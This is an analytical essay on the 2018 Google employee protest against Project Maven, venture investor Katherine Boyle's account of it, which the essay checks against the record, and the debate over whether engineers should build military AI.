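# Katherine Boyle on Google's Project Maven Protest and Tech Workers Who Refuse Defense Work

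## The 2018 protest at Google and Katherine Boyle's place in defense investing

Katherine Boyle, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sees the 2018 protest by Google employees against a Pentagon contract as the point when Silicon Valley was most distant from the US military and began to move closer again. The contract was part of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply AI to military imagery, beginning with drone video. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work, about a dozen resigned, and in June 2018 Google told its staff that it would let the contract expire.

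### What Project Maven asked of Google

Military drones were collecting more video than human analysts could watch. On April 26, 2017, Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense memo that founded Project Maven, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). It created a team to turn the Pentagon's mass of data into usable intelligence quickly, starting by automating part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. Once that succeeded, Work wanted similar technology in other areas of military intelligence.

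The method is ordinary computer vision. People label objects such as trucks, buildings and people in stored footage, and engineers use the labeled examples to train an algorithm to recognize them. The software then detects and classifies objects in incoming video and flags images for an analyst to review. Marine Corps Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, described the plan at a 2017 conference covered in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The software was to recognize 38 classes of object, and Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before. He said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon." But he also said that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects."

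Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* reported that Google's role was to supply programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning library, and help apply them to object recognition. A company spokesperson told them that the data were unclassified and that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only." Since anyone can download TensorFlow, Google could also argue that it was giving the military nothing special. Kate Conger called that argument a red herring in an interview with the radio program On the Media, because Google had accepted a contract, taken millions of dollars and provided technical support.

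Google's own records support Conger's account. An internal timeline, obtained for The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), shows that a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base on October 27, 2017 to meet the Air Force analysts who would test and use the product. Google engineers kept working with the military to customize and improve the product for these users, down to the user interface. They described the core technology as detection, classification and "(limited) tracking" of certain objects, and were considering harder uses that the customer had asked about.

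The results of this work could also feed into a strike. The Intercept (2018) reported that the program was meant to help analysts interpret images from a fleet of 1,100 drones in order to better target bombing against the Islamic State. That is compatible with what Google said. The software labels an object, a person checks the label, and commanders may then use the intelligence to choose a target. Google stressed the human check, while many of the protesters focused on the targeting that could follow.

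Google won the 18-month Project Maven contract in September 2017 as a subcontractor, through a Virginia company called ECS Federal. Diane Greene, then chief executive of Google's cloud business, told employees that it was worth "only" $9 million. But in leaked emails from September 2017, Aileen Black of the defense sales team put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over the 18 months. Black's figure is more credible because she was briefing colleagues and didn't have to calm worried staff.

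Black added that spending was budgeted at $250 million a year as the program grew. The Intercept took this as Google's expected revenue, but she may have meant the budget of the whole program, of which Google would have received part. Either way, Google's sales team cared less about this money than about what might follow. Google then had no cloud service for secret government data, while Amazon and Microsoft did. Black wrote that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless." She also tied Maven to the Pentagon's move to the cloud, for which a $10 billion, ten-year contract was coming up for bids.

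### From disclosure to Google's AI principles

Google had arranged to keep the work quiet. Under its agreement with ECS Federal, neither company could issue a press release without the other's consent, and Black wrote that the Pentagon would say nothing about Google without the company's approval. But she warned that the news would get out eventually and suggested releasing it on Google's terms. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, worried about what would happen if the press picked up the idea that Google was secretly building AI weapons.

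Most employees learned of Maven from one another. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), based on interviews with 32 current and former employees, reports that several senior engineers had already raised objections with management. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, then drew attention to the project in an internal blog post, coworkers recalled in an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group. Word began to spread through the company in late February 2018. On March 6, Conger and Cameron published their story in Gizmodo, and Google confirmed the work to Fortune the same day, according to *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018).

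Management first tried to discuss the project with employees. At an all-hands meeting in March, an employee told executives that she had left a job at the Department of Defense to avoid contributing to military technology, and asked how she could let management know that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, Google's cofounder, replied that being able to ask the question was itself a powerful voice. The company then held three town halls on the ethics of AI. The protest's organizers made sure that someone asked about Maven every week, handed out stickers and kept count of how many people quit.

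They also wrote the Maven letter, a petition telling chief executive Sundar Pichai that "Google should not be in the business of war." They demanded that Google cancel the contract, and they made a second demand that reports describe slightly differently. Gizmodo (2018) described it as a policy against future military work of any kind, while The Intercept (2019) quoted the petition as asking Google to swear off "warfare technology." It is safer to rely on the quoted words, which are narrower, since a company could renounce warfare technology and still sell the Pentagon an email system.

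The letter became public on April 4, 2018, when *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported in The New York Times that it had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. The count kept rising. Gizmodo reported nearly 4,000 in mid-May, and Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018) reported more than 4,000 on May 16. Kowitt put the eventual total at nearly 5,000. Google and its parent company, Alphabet, had more than 100,000 employees by 2019, so roughly one in twenty signed. Google described its activist employees as a small but vocal group. The share who signed supports that description, but it doesn't show what the employees who didn't sign thought.

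News of the resignations came on May 14, according to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018). About a dozen people were leaving, in what Gizmodo called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some objected to the use of algorithms in potentially lethal work, or to Google doing military work at all. Others complained that executives had become less open and willing to listen, and a few had grievances unrelated to the Pentagon, such as Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "dozens" of resignations. The smaller number is more credible because Gizmodo's reporters had spoken to several of the people leaving, and The Intercept still counted nearly a dozen on June 1. Hendrix (2026), in *Google Employees Push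 Back on Government Surveillance Contracts*, also gives about a dozen.

More than 700 academics supported the protest with their own letter. They called on Google to end the contract, and on Google and Alphabet to commit not to develop military technology or allow personal data to be used for military purposes. In April, the Tech Workers Coalition, an industry-wide group, started a petition asking Amazon and IBM to refuse Pentagon work too.

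On Friday, June 1, 2018, Greene told the cloud staff that Google would not renew its Project Maven contract. She said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to attendees cited in Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). At a conference later that year, Pichai played down the pressure. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said, adding that he had listened to the people actually working on AI. Greene's explanation deserves more weight because she gave it to her own staff on the day she announced the decision, whereas Pichai was speaking in public and had an obvious reason not to encourage another petition.

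Six days later, on June 7, Google published its AI principles. They listed seven objectives, including social benefit, safety testing and accountability to people. They also listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

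Most of the activists regarded this as a victory, but it only partly met the two demands. Google kept working on the contract until its term ended in March 2019 rather than cancelling it. The principles ruled out weapons but did not clearly rule out Maven, because it is debatable whether software that labels trucks for an analyst "directly" facilitates injury. The handover suggests that Google read its own rule narrowly. An unnamed technology company took over the work, and Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept that that company would run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service. Walker wrote that Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. Google removed the pledge on weapons in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

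The Maven protest is easy to confuse with a later walkout, in November 2018, when some 20,000 Google employees in 50 cities left their offices to protest the company's handling of sexual harassment. But Kowitt traces part of their anger to earlier disputes over business decisions made in secret, including Maven.

### Boyle's career and American Dynamism

Boyle started out as a general-assignment reporter at The Washington Post, according to Payload's *Pathfinder #0004*, and then moved into venture capital. Gilbert and Rosenthal, in *American Dynamism*, say she worked first at Founders Fund and then at General Catalyst. At General Catalyst she led an investment in the weapons maker Anduril in 2017, the same year Google took on Maven, so her commitment to defense companies predates the protest.

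By May 2021 Boyle was running a new unit at General Catalyst for startups that take on problems usually left to governments, with aerospace and defense as one of its five areas. Shen (2021) interviewed her at the launch for *Good enough for government work?*. Boyle described a "sea change" over the previous five years in how venture-backed defense companies worked with the Pentagon, and she credited Ash Carter, secretary of defense under President Obama, with reviving the relationship. Shen herself raised the point that worried employees had led companies such as Google to shy away from defense contracts.

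Boyle joined Andreessen Horowitz later in 2021. On January 14, 2022, the firm published *Building American Dynamism* (Boyle, 2022), the essay that made her name in the field. She argues that American institutions, including the military, have lost public trust and competence while the technology sector has kept growing, and that national renewal depends on "technologists building companies that support the national interest," which she calls American Dynamism.

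She gives three reasons why startups can now do such work. First, private capital is available for expensive projects, and she thinks investors monitor results better than officials do. Second, talented young people who might once have entered public service are joining startups instead. Third, the government has become a more willing customer, which she traces to the early 2010s, when the Pentagon realized it might be unable to compete with adversaries without links to the technology industry. To support the first reason, she compares roughly $1 trillion invested in US venture-backed companies over two decades with $6 trillion spent on the War on Terror and nation-building in Afghanistan, and attributes the difference in outcomes to incentives. The comparison is loose because a war and a portfolio of startups have no common measure of success.

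The essay covers defense along with housing, education, ports and policing. Boyle mentions Anduril alongside Shield AI and Skydio, two makers of autonomous drones, but she does not mention Project Maven or the Google protest. The closest she comes is a prediction that "Washington and Silicon Valley are going to have to become friends."

American Dynamism is also the name of the investment practice Boyle cofounded. A companion post, *Investing in American Dynamism* (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2022), listed its fields as aerospace, defense, education, housing, transportation, public safety, supply chain, industrials and manufacturing. The firm's current biography of her, a16z's *Katherine Boyle*, gives a shorter list: aerospace, defense, manufacturing and critical infrastructure. Boyle invests in companies that gain when engineers and the Pentagon work together. She sits on the boards of Apex Space,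 which builds satellites, Northwood Space, which builds ground stations for them, and Hadrian, which runs automated factories for aerospace and defense parts. She is also a board observer at Saronic, which makes autonomous boats, and Castelion, which is developing hypersonic missiles.

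## What Boyle says happened, checked against the record

Boyle's account of the Maven protest comes mainly from three interviews she gave seven or eight years later. She is right that Silicon Valley has become more open to defense work since then. But she dates the protest a year too early, which lets her present it as the reason Anduril was founded.

### Her account of the protest

In January 2025, Boyle appeared on the Invested podcast, hosted by Michael Eisenberg, a venture investor in Israel. Eisenberg contrasted Google's protesters with Israel, where he said the whole technology industry comes out of the military. He asked whether there were "two Americas," one of which didn't want to do defense work. Boyle replied that she would probably have said yes a few years earlier, but that the best engineers now wanted to work on the hardest problems. She said many of the founders she backed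 had come from SpaceX or from Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to the military, and a good number were veterans.

When Eisenberg returned to the subject of Google, Boyle said that "the height was 2017," when employees "stormed out because of Project Maven." She called this "the impetus for Anduril, too." She said people realized that the greatest American companies would not work with the Pentagon, so someone had to build new ones that would. She added that Google had "reversed course" on some of this, and that if it now saw value in defense work, people should forgive it and let it take part. The following month, Google also dropped its pledge on weapons, according to Fortune (2026).

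On the Shawn Ryan Show in July 2025 (*SRS #216 Katherine Boyle*), Boyle said that the protesters made up less than 1 percent of Google's staff.

She gave the longest version of the history at WSJ Invest Live, an investor event. Andreessen Horowitz published the recording on February 17, 2026, as an episode of The a16z Show titled *The Next 25 Years of Defense Innovation*. Andy Serwer, editor at large of Barron's, asked how the American Dynamism practice came about and whether Boyle discussed it with the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Serwer hadn't mentioned Google, but Boyle brought up Maven as the end of a period of about 15 years after the dot-com bust when few people in Silicon Valley thought of technology as patriotic. In 2017, she said, Google refused to work with the Pentagon and "there was a walkout of employees." Then, she said, "patriotic engineers" decided they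 did want to work with the military, "and that's when Anduril was founded," along with a number of similar companies.

Boyle traces the drift away from defense to a change in who became an engineer. By her account, Lockheed employed several times as many people in Silicon Valley as Hewlett-Packard did in the 1950s and 1960s, and the Pentagon bought much of what the young industry made. She says the engineers of that generation had often grown up on farms, working with their hands, while Facebook's generation learned to write software in college dormitories. She thinks most engineers lost touch with defense because they had stopped building physical things, and that moral objections came later.

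Other parts of the same interview suggest that the Pentagon also kept Silicon Valley at a distance. Boyle said that SpaceX and Palantir both had to sue the government before they could compete for contracts. Both companies wanted the work, and a protest at Google can't explain their trouble with procurement, the process by which the Pentagon chooses and pays its suppliers.

### A petition in 2018, not a walkout in 2017

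Google was working on Maven by late 2017, but most of its employees did not learn of the project until late February 2018. The dispute peaked that spring. Fortune (2018), citing Defense One, described a town hall in the second week of April at which Diane Greene said she was sorry that Google had signed the contract without ethical principles in place. She promised that the company would not take on more work like Maven until it had them.

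Boyle's date is a year early, which would be a minor slip if she had said it only once. But she gave 2017 in both interviews, a year apart, and told Eisenberg that almost eight years had passed, which fits 2017 but not 2018. The announcer who introduced the WSJ recording also gave 2017. Boyle said "we always mark it" when she described the moment, so this seems to be the version people at her firm tell one another.

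Boyle's word "walkout" is a smaller error. Google employees did stage a mass walkout, but it was over sexual harassment and began on November 1, 2018, five months after the Maven decision. Kowitt describes how it started with 100 people leaving the Tokyo office. Thirteen hours later, so many were leaving Google's New York headquarters that the elevators were full. Nothing like that happened over Maven. Employees protested Maven with a petition and resignations, and PBS News Hour's *Amid employee pressure, Google drops Project Maven account* reports that some also refused to do the work. WIRED's *The Line Between Big Tech and Defense Work* quotes an engineer as saying that others were waiting for job offers before they quit too.

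Boyle may have confused the two protests, or she may have meant the resignations, since "stormed out" is a colorful but fair description of quitting. A transcription error is unlikely, because the announcer also spoke of employees "walking out." Correcting this detail would not weaken her argument, which depends only on the fact that Google's employees objected and Google gave way.

Her description of what the employees objected to is less accurate. She said that they refused to work "with the US Government" and that Google refused to work with the Pentagon. The demand in the Maven letter was limited to warfare technology, and Google declined to renew one contract while continuing other work for the military. This bears on her conclusion that new companies had to be built because the existing ones wouldn't help, since Google was turning down weapons work but still wanted the Pentagon as a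 customer.

### The share of Google's staff

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about 85,000 employees at the end of March 2018, so one percent would be 850 people. The 4,000 employees who had signed the Maven letter by mid-May were 4.7 percent of the staff, and if the total eventually came near 5,000, the share was almost 6 percent. Some of the 85,000 worked for Alphabet's other companies, so the share of Google's own employees was slightly higher.

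Boyle's figure of less than 1 percent is right only for the people who resigned. A dozen out of 85,000 employees is about 0.014 percent. The figure is far too low for the walkout she seems to have in mind, which some 20,000 people, more than a fifth of the company, joined in November 2018.

This error weakens her argument, because she uses the figure to say that a tiny group of activists decided the matter for everyone else. She is right that the signers were a small minority, but there were at least four times as many as she said, and dozens were senior engineers, whom Google would have found hard to replace.

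### Whether the protest led to Anduril

Palmer Luckey, founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus, started Anduril in 2017 with four others, three of whom had worked at Palantir. According to General Catalyst's *The Story of Anduril* (2025), the firm invested in Anduril's seed round, a startup's first substantial funding, that same year. Boyle worked at General Catalyst and was among Anduril's early backers there. The protest became public in 2018, so it can't have prompted Anduril's founding or General Catalyst's decision to back it.

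The correct dates also undermine the story's logic. In 2017 Google was competing for Pentagon business and winning it, and its sales team hoped for much more. Google had not turned the Pentagon down, so an investor considering Anduril that year could not have been reacting to a refusal.

Boyle used to explain the investment differently. Acquisition Talk's *The investment thesis behind Anduril* (2021) quotes her from another podcast, Venture Stories, where she said that the Pentagon didn't know how to buy commercial products off the shelf and that nobody in 70 years had built a defense contractor as large as Anduril wanted to become. She thought the founders were an extraordinary team with a plausible plan to change both. She didn't mention Google or Maven in that passage. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, gave a similar reason in an interview with Andreessen Horowitz, saying the founders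 thought there was a better way to make defense technology, beginning with large numbers of cheap autonomous systems.

General Catalyst's history likewise focuses on slow procurement and the big contractors' trouble recruiting good engineers. But it also says, in Boyle's favor, that the founders knew the best software engineers would be hard to attract to defense work, and that they wrote an ethical framework for the company partly for that reason. If so, they were already dealing in 2017 with the reluctance that became public at Google a year later. I think this is the most charitable reading of Boyle's remark, though the firm wrote its account in 2025, seven years after the protest.

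The record better supports a weaker claim, that the protest may have helped Anduril after it was founded. Startup Intros (2018), a funding database, dates the company's next round, of $41 million, to June 1, 2018, the day Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract. That date may be a placeholder because it is the first of the month, and investors would have agreed to the terms earlier in any case. But the money arrived around the time Google's troubles were in the news.

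*Secretive Defense Tech Startup Anduril Reaches Unicorn Status* (Marinova, 2019) reported that investors valued Anduril at more than $1 billion by September 2019. Andreessen Horowitz joined that funding round, and its announcement acknowledged that some in the industry considered it controversial to serve defense and security agencies, then added, "We do not." By then, immigrant-rights activists were protesting Anduril too, because it sold surveillance towers for the Mexican border. Fortune (2020) observed that Anduril was finding an opportunity in work that some consumer technology companies avoided. Google's withdrawal would have made that opportunity easier to see. This evidence doesn't show how many engineers or investors came to Anduril because of Maven, and Boyle gives no figures.

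### The invasion of Ukraine as a rival explanation

Boyle also attributes Silicon Valley's change of heart to the war in Ukraine, which she told a conference in October 2024 "changed everything about how young people think" about the Pentagon's work (Fortune, 2024). Before that, she said, she would be "laughed out of rooms" for asking whether a company sold to the military. At WSJ Invest Live, a few minutes before she told the Maven story, she again called Russia's invasion the moment that changed everything. She said the invasion came three weeks after her firm announced the American Dynamism practice. The gap was nearly six weeks, from January 14 to February 24, 2022, but the difference doesn't affect her explanation.

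Her best evidence is the reception of Castelion, the hypersonic missile company. She said that if she had backed such a company a couple of years earlier, people would have thrown her out of the room and called her horrible names. When Andreessen Horowitz invested in 2023, there was "not a peep." This is one investor's impression, and the earlier reaction is hypothetical. Still, a change of mood between about 2020 and 2023 fits the invasion much better than a protest in 2018. Boyle also says that a new group of founders, many of them from SpaceX and Palantir, set out to build for their country after 2022.

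By Boyle's own account just before the invasion, much of the change in attitude that she later credited to the war had already happened. In January 2022 she gave a 40-minute interview to the Acquisition Talk podcast about Silicon Valley and the Pentagon, and she never mentioned Maven. She credited the Pentagon, which had recognized in 2015 that it had a technology problem and sent officials around Silicon Valley to ask for help. The hardest part, she said, was getting the two sides to want to work together, and "that's been done." She said that defense companies had received an amount of capital over the previous five years that would once have been unthinkable, and that many graduates of the best engineering programs already wanted to work on the Pentagon's problems.

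She worried then that the change wouldn't last. At a defense conference in late 2021, she had warned that founders and investors might give up within about two years. Startups raise money every 18 to 24 months, she explained on the podcast, and the Pentagon was giving them small research contracts while the large production contracts went to the prime contractors, established companies such as Lockheed Martin. A young company can raise its first rounds with research contracts, but by the next round investors want to see a customer buying the product, and without one the company fails. She thought production contracts of $20 million for as few as five companies would be enough to keep private capital coming. In *How to Win the Fight for America* (Boyle, 2023), she recalled the warning and again blamed the procurement process.

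The two periods are consistent if they involved different investors. Boyle said at WSJ Invest Live that very few investors were interested in defense before 2022, and that she and her partner David Ulevitch teamed up partly because they were tired of competing for the same deals. That small group had been investing in defense companies since about 2017, before the Google protest. The rest of the industry joined them after the invasion, and she now says that every venture firm in Silicon Valley invests in defense.

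Anduril's valuation doesn't show a clear turning point at either event. It nearly doubled in the ten months to July 2020, to about $1.9 billion, then grew by an average of roughly 70 percent a year to reach $30.5 billion by August 2025. That pace is harder to sustain as a company gets larger, so the invasion of Ukraine may well have helped, but Anduril was also winning contracts and adding products throughout. The invasion better explains why defense investing became respectable across Silicon Valley. Boyle's own statements from 2021 and 2022 suggest that the small group that started earlier was motivated by the Pentagon's outreach and the chance to compete with the prime contractors. The protest at Google came too late to have prompted them.

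## Whether engineers should help build military AI

Boyle wants engineers to help build military AI because she thinks the US could lose a war without their help. The protesters at Google thought working on Maven would make them partly responsible for killing. Maven's history after Google left is a partial test of both views.

### Boyle's argument

Boyle made most of the argument in her January 2022 interview with Acquisition Talk and at an October 2024 conference that Fortune covered. It has four premises and a conclusion:

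1. Rivals make their best engineers do military work. Boyle said in 2024 that Russia and China "have no problem" doing this because they are dictatorships. In 2022 she said that China picks its best companies and forces them to work with the state.
2. Military strength now depends on software, which the prime contractors are bad at. Boyle said in 2022 that they deliver hardware very well but won't deliver software, while America's adversaries are very good at both software and AI.
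3. The US can't compel its engineers, so it has to attract them. Boyle dates the problem to 1973, when the draft ended. She thinks the country stopped expecting its most privileged people to serve and may never recover that expectation, so it will have to pay for talent.
4. Better weapons deter war, and if war comes anyway, they make it quicker and more precise. This was her answer in 2024 to a question about the ethics of defense technology.
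5. Refusing to help therefore raises the risk of war or defeat. If young technologists won't work with the Pentagon, she said, "we are going to lose the battle of the future."

### The case for refusing

Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* (2018) includes the full text of the Maven letter. Diane Greene had assured employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that this ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications," because the military could easily use the software to assist with those tasks once it had it. They also rejected similar work by Microsoft and Amazon as a justification for Google's. They wrote that Google had a motto of "don't be evil" and billions of users who trusted it, and that it could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies.

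Much of the letter concerns Google's own interests. The signers warned that Maven would damage the company's brand and make it harder to hire good people. Those are reasons for Google to stay out of "the business of war," but they don't settle whether another company should do the work. Near the end, the signers also made a general moral claim, calling it unacceptable to help the US government with military surveillance with potentially lethal results.

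Academics who supported the protest, including Lucy Suchman, Lilly Irani and Peter Asaro, made a broader case in *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* (2018), an open letter published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They objected to the drone campaign that Maven would serve. In what the military calls signature strikes, it attacks unidentified people because their behavior, seen from the air, resembles that of militants. The academics wrote that better image analysis could not fix this because the problem was whom the military counted as a target. They cited its practice of classing all adult men in an area as militants.

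The academics also predicted that commanders would come to trust the software and be tempted to reduce or remove human review. The Pentagon already planned to install image analysis on drones, including armed ones, and the academics saw only "a short step" from there to drones that kill without supervision. They wanted Google to support a treaty banning autonomous weapons. In *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped*, Asaro objects partly on grounds of nationality, asking why a company with users all over the world should strengthen one country's military.

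Laura Nolan, an engineer in Dublin who had worked at Google for nine years, objected to the surveillance itself. She told the Internet Health Report (2022) that in late 2017 a colleague told her that her team would have to help build data centers for classified information because of Maven. As she understood the plan, the system would track everyone in an area in near real time, and an analyst could click on a house to see a timeline of its inhabitants' contacts. She cited a 2012 report on a part of Pakistan where people living under drones were afraid to attend funerals or send their children to school.

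Google's AI principles did not reassure her. They ruled out weapons, but she called the weapon "the tip of the spear" and said Google was interested in the great deal of surveillance and analysis behind it. She thought the promise to respect international norms on surveillance was empty because no such norms existed. The principles finally convinced her to resign.

### Rivals, software and the end of the draft

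Boyle's position on software is well supported. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, interviewed Drew Cukor every Friday for a year for her 2026 book *Project Maven*. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor regarded Google as the global "A team." He first approached DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's AI research labs, and turned to Google Cloud when that failed. General Catalyst, Boyle's former employer, blamed the Pentagon's purchasing process in *Investing in Defense* (2019). It said officials write pages of requirements on how a company must solve a problem, which may suit a battleship but not software.

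The prime contractors still had a part in the work, though. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) counted at least 21 software and AI companies that helped develop Maven's later software, and Raytheon was one of the participants. The Pentagon didn't need any particular software company as long as it had good ones.

Boyle's claim about China's engineers is harder to assess because she gave no examples. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss how far fear of China has driven American work on military AI. Manson thinks the US partly invented the fear to justify the work, since American military documents discussed AI warfare before Chinese ones did. But who wrote about it first matters less once both countries are building military AI.

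The academics proposed a treaty as the alternative to an arms race. Boyle did not discuss one in the 2022 interview, and Fortune's report of the 2024 panel doesn't mention one. So far, there has been little progress toward a treaty for her to respond to. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than a decade of effort at the United Nations has not produced even an agreed definition of autonomy.

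The end of the military draft doesn't support as strong a conclusion as Boyle wants. A country that can't compel its engineers needs only enough willing ones, and by her own account the United States already had many in 2022. Startups could get the larger contracts she wanted without anyone at Google changing their mind. Her appeal to national service also gives an engineer in Dublin little reason to help. That engineer might still want to help defend democracies in general, but that is a different argument from Boyle's.

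### Maven after Google

Google's algorithms remained in use after its contract ended. Kraus writes that they supported operations in Afghanistan, and that the company that took over from Google maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon were also willing to continue.

Besides algorithms, Cukor had wanted Google to provide what Manson calls "a kind of Google Earth for war," a digital map where an officer could click a dot to get a target's coordinates. When Google left, he took the idea to Palantir, which developed a pilot over about six months in competition with other companies. It became Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for intelligence and targeting. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025.

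The early software was poor. Manson told Hendrix that the team first tried it in Somalia, partly because a failure there wouldn't upset many people. The labels flickered and marked everything in view, so the operators disconnected it. They tried it again after the team sent someone to work alongside them, and during one live raid it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen.

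Reports of Maven's accuracy conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* says that a week into combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Kraus writes that more than half of its detections in the same early period were wrong. Both could be right if they measure different things. Suppose a video shows 100 trucks, and the software labels 80 of them as trucks, along with 100 rocks and shadows. It has found 80 percent of the trucks, but 100 of its 180 labels, or 56 percent, are wrong.

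The software also did worse in unfamiliar places. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle rather than dusty ground. In Ukraine, snow and tanks with their turrets blown off caused the algorithms to make errors. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the models, sometimes overnight.

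Maven proved useful on a large scale in Ukraine. By May 2022, three months after Russia invaded, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was often sending the Ukrainians "points of interest," a phrase that avoided calling them targets. Kraus reports that the corps shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. The US then supplied rocket launchers with GPS-guided missiles, which made it easier for Ukraine to hit these points.

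In 2026 the US used Maven Smart System in its own war against Iran. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 12,000 by early April. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. That probably gives the software too much credit. Manson cautioned that AI might not be the reason for the number, and Probasco's study points to labor savings instead. In exercises, about 20 people using the system matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. This suggests that the military could already work quickly if it assigned enough people.

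### Whether better weapons prevent war

A weapon deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it and expects it to work. Some of the systems Boyle favors could meet that test. Manson told Bateman that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, has talked publicly about using large numbers of autonomous systems to hold off a Chinese invasion of Taiwan for a month, which would leave time for reinforcements and diplomacy. If China's leaders believe this would work, they have a reason not to invade.

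The military first used Maven against militants in Somalia and Afghanistan who were already fighting, which had little to do with deterrence. Deterrence also doesn't restrain the country that owns the weapon, as the war in Iran illustrates. That war also counts against the idea that better targeting makes wars quick. As of April, Manson said, the US had not achieved its stated aims despite striking a huge number of targets. She cites Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker who argued in 1899 that better weapons would produce longer wars and stalemate, not decisive victories.

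Ukraine is a better example for Boyle because Maven helped a country defend itself against an invasion. Maven did not prevent that war or make it short, but an engineer could reasonably be proud of having worked on the project. The Maven letter asked Google to refuse to build any warfare technology, which would have ruled out that help too.

Deterrence can justify some military AI, but the case has to be made for each system. In the remarks Fortune reported, Boyle used deterrence to defend defense technology in general and named nothing that engineers should refuse to build. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026), Anduril cofounder Trae Stephens makes a similar argument, which the article compares to the case for nuclear weapons. Boyle and Stephens both invest in companies that profit when the Pentagon accepts this argument,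 which doesn't make it wrong but is a good reason to ask for evidence.

### Precision and the number of strikes

Boyle responded to the worry about civilian deaths in 2024, saying that new technology lets the military operate more precisely and do less harm to civilians. This is plausible for a single strike, since software that detects a person in the bushes could also detect a child in a courtyard. One Google engineer who had opposed Maven complained to Manson that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how." Kraus replies, fairly, that spotting civilians quickly is one way.

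The academics' objection is harder to answer. A precise missile can still kill people who are no threat if its operators choose the wrong target, for example because their intelligence is outdated. On the first day of the Iran war, a US Tomahawk missile hit a girls' elementary school and killed more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls, according to a transcript of NPR's Fresh Air copied by Stealth Edit Watch. A preliminary military investigation found that outdated intelligence was the likely cause. In March the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven played any part, so the strike isn't evidence against the software.

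Total harm also depends on how many strikes commanders order. If better software halved the average number of civilians killed per strike, but commanders ordered five times as many strikes, civilian deaths would be two and a half times as high. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterward. Faster processing removes one of the limits on the number of strikes, though processing a target is not the same as attacking it.

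CSIS maintains that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor, because analysts can easily check the AI's labels. But one officer described to Manson how he approved the algorithm's conclusions, saying "Accept. Accept. Accept," and at that pace the check can become a formality.

Kraus concludes that the overall effect of automation on civilian deaths is unclear. To settle the question, the military would have to publish how many strikes it carries out and how many civilians it kills per strike, with and without the software. In the remarks Fortune reported, Boyle addressed only the harm from each strike, not whether easier targeting would lead to more strikes.

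### How far labeling images is from killing

In 2018, Maven's defenders usually argued that it was not an autonomous weapon. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had just published a book on such weapons, told Harshaw (2018), in *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn’t Here Yet*, that Maven was meant to process drone imagery so that people could understand it. He said drones spend most of their time just watching. His description of the software was correct in 2018.

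But the people who started Maven had larger plans. Bob Work told Manson that for him AI had always been about pursuing autonomy, both in software that finds targets and in machines that go to the front. Manson found that the team had also wanted from the beginning to put AI on drones and perhaps missiles. Officials said publicly at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson says she can show "quite robustly" that targeting was the intention. She calls the campaigners' concerns well founded.

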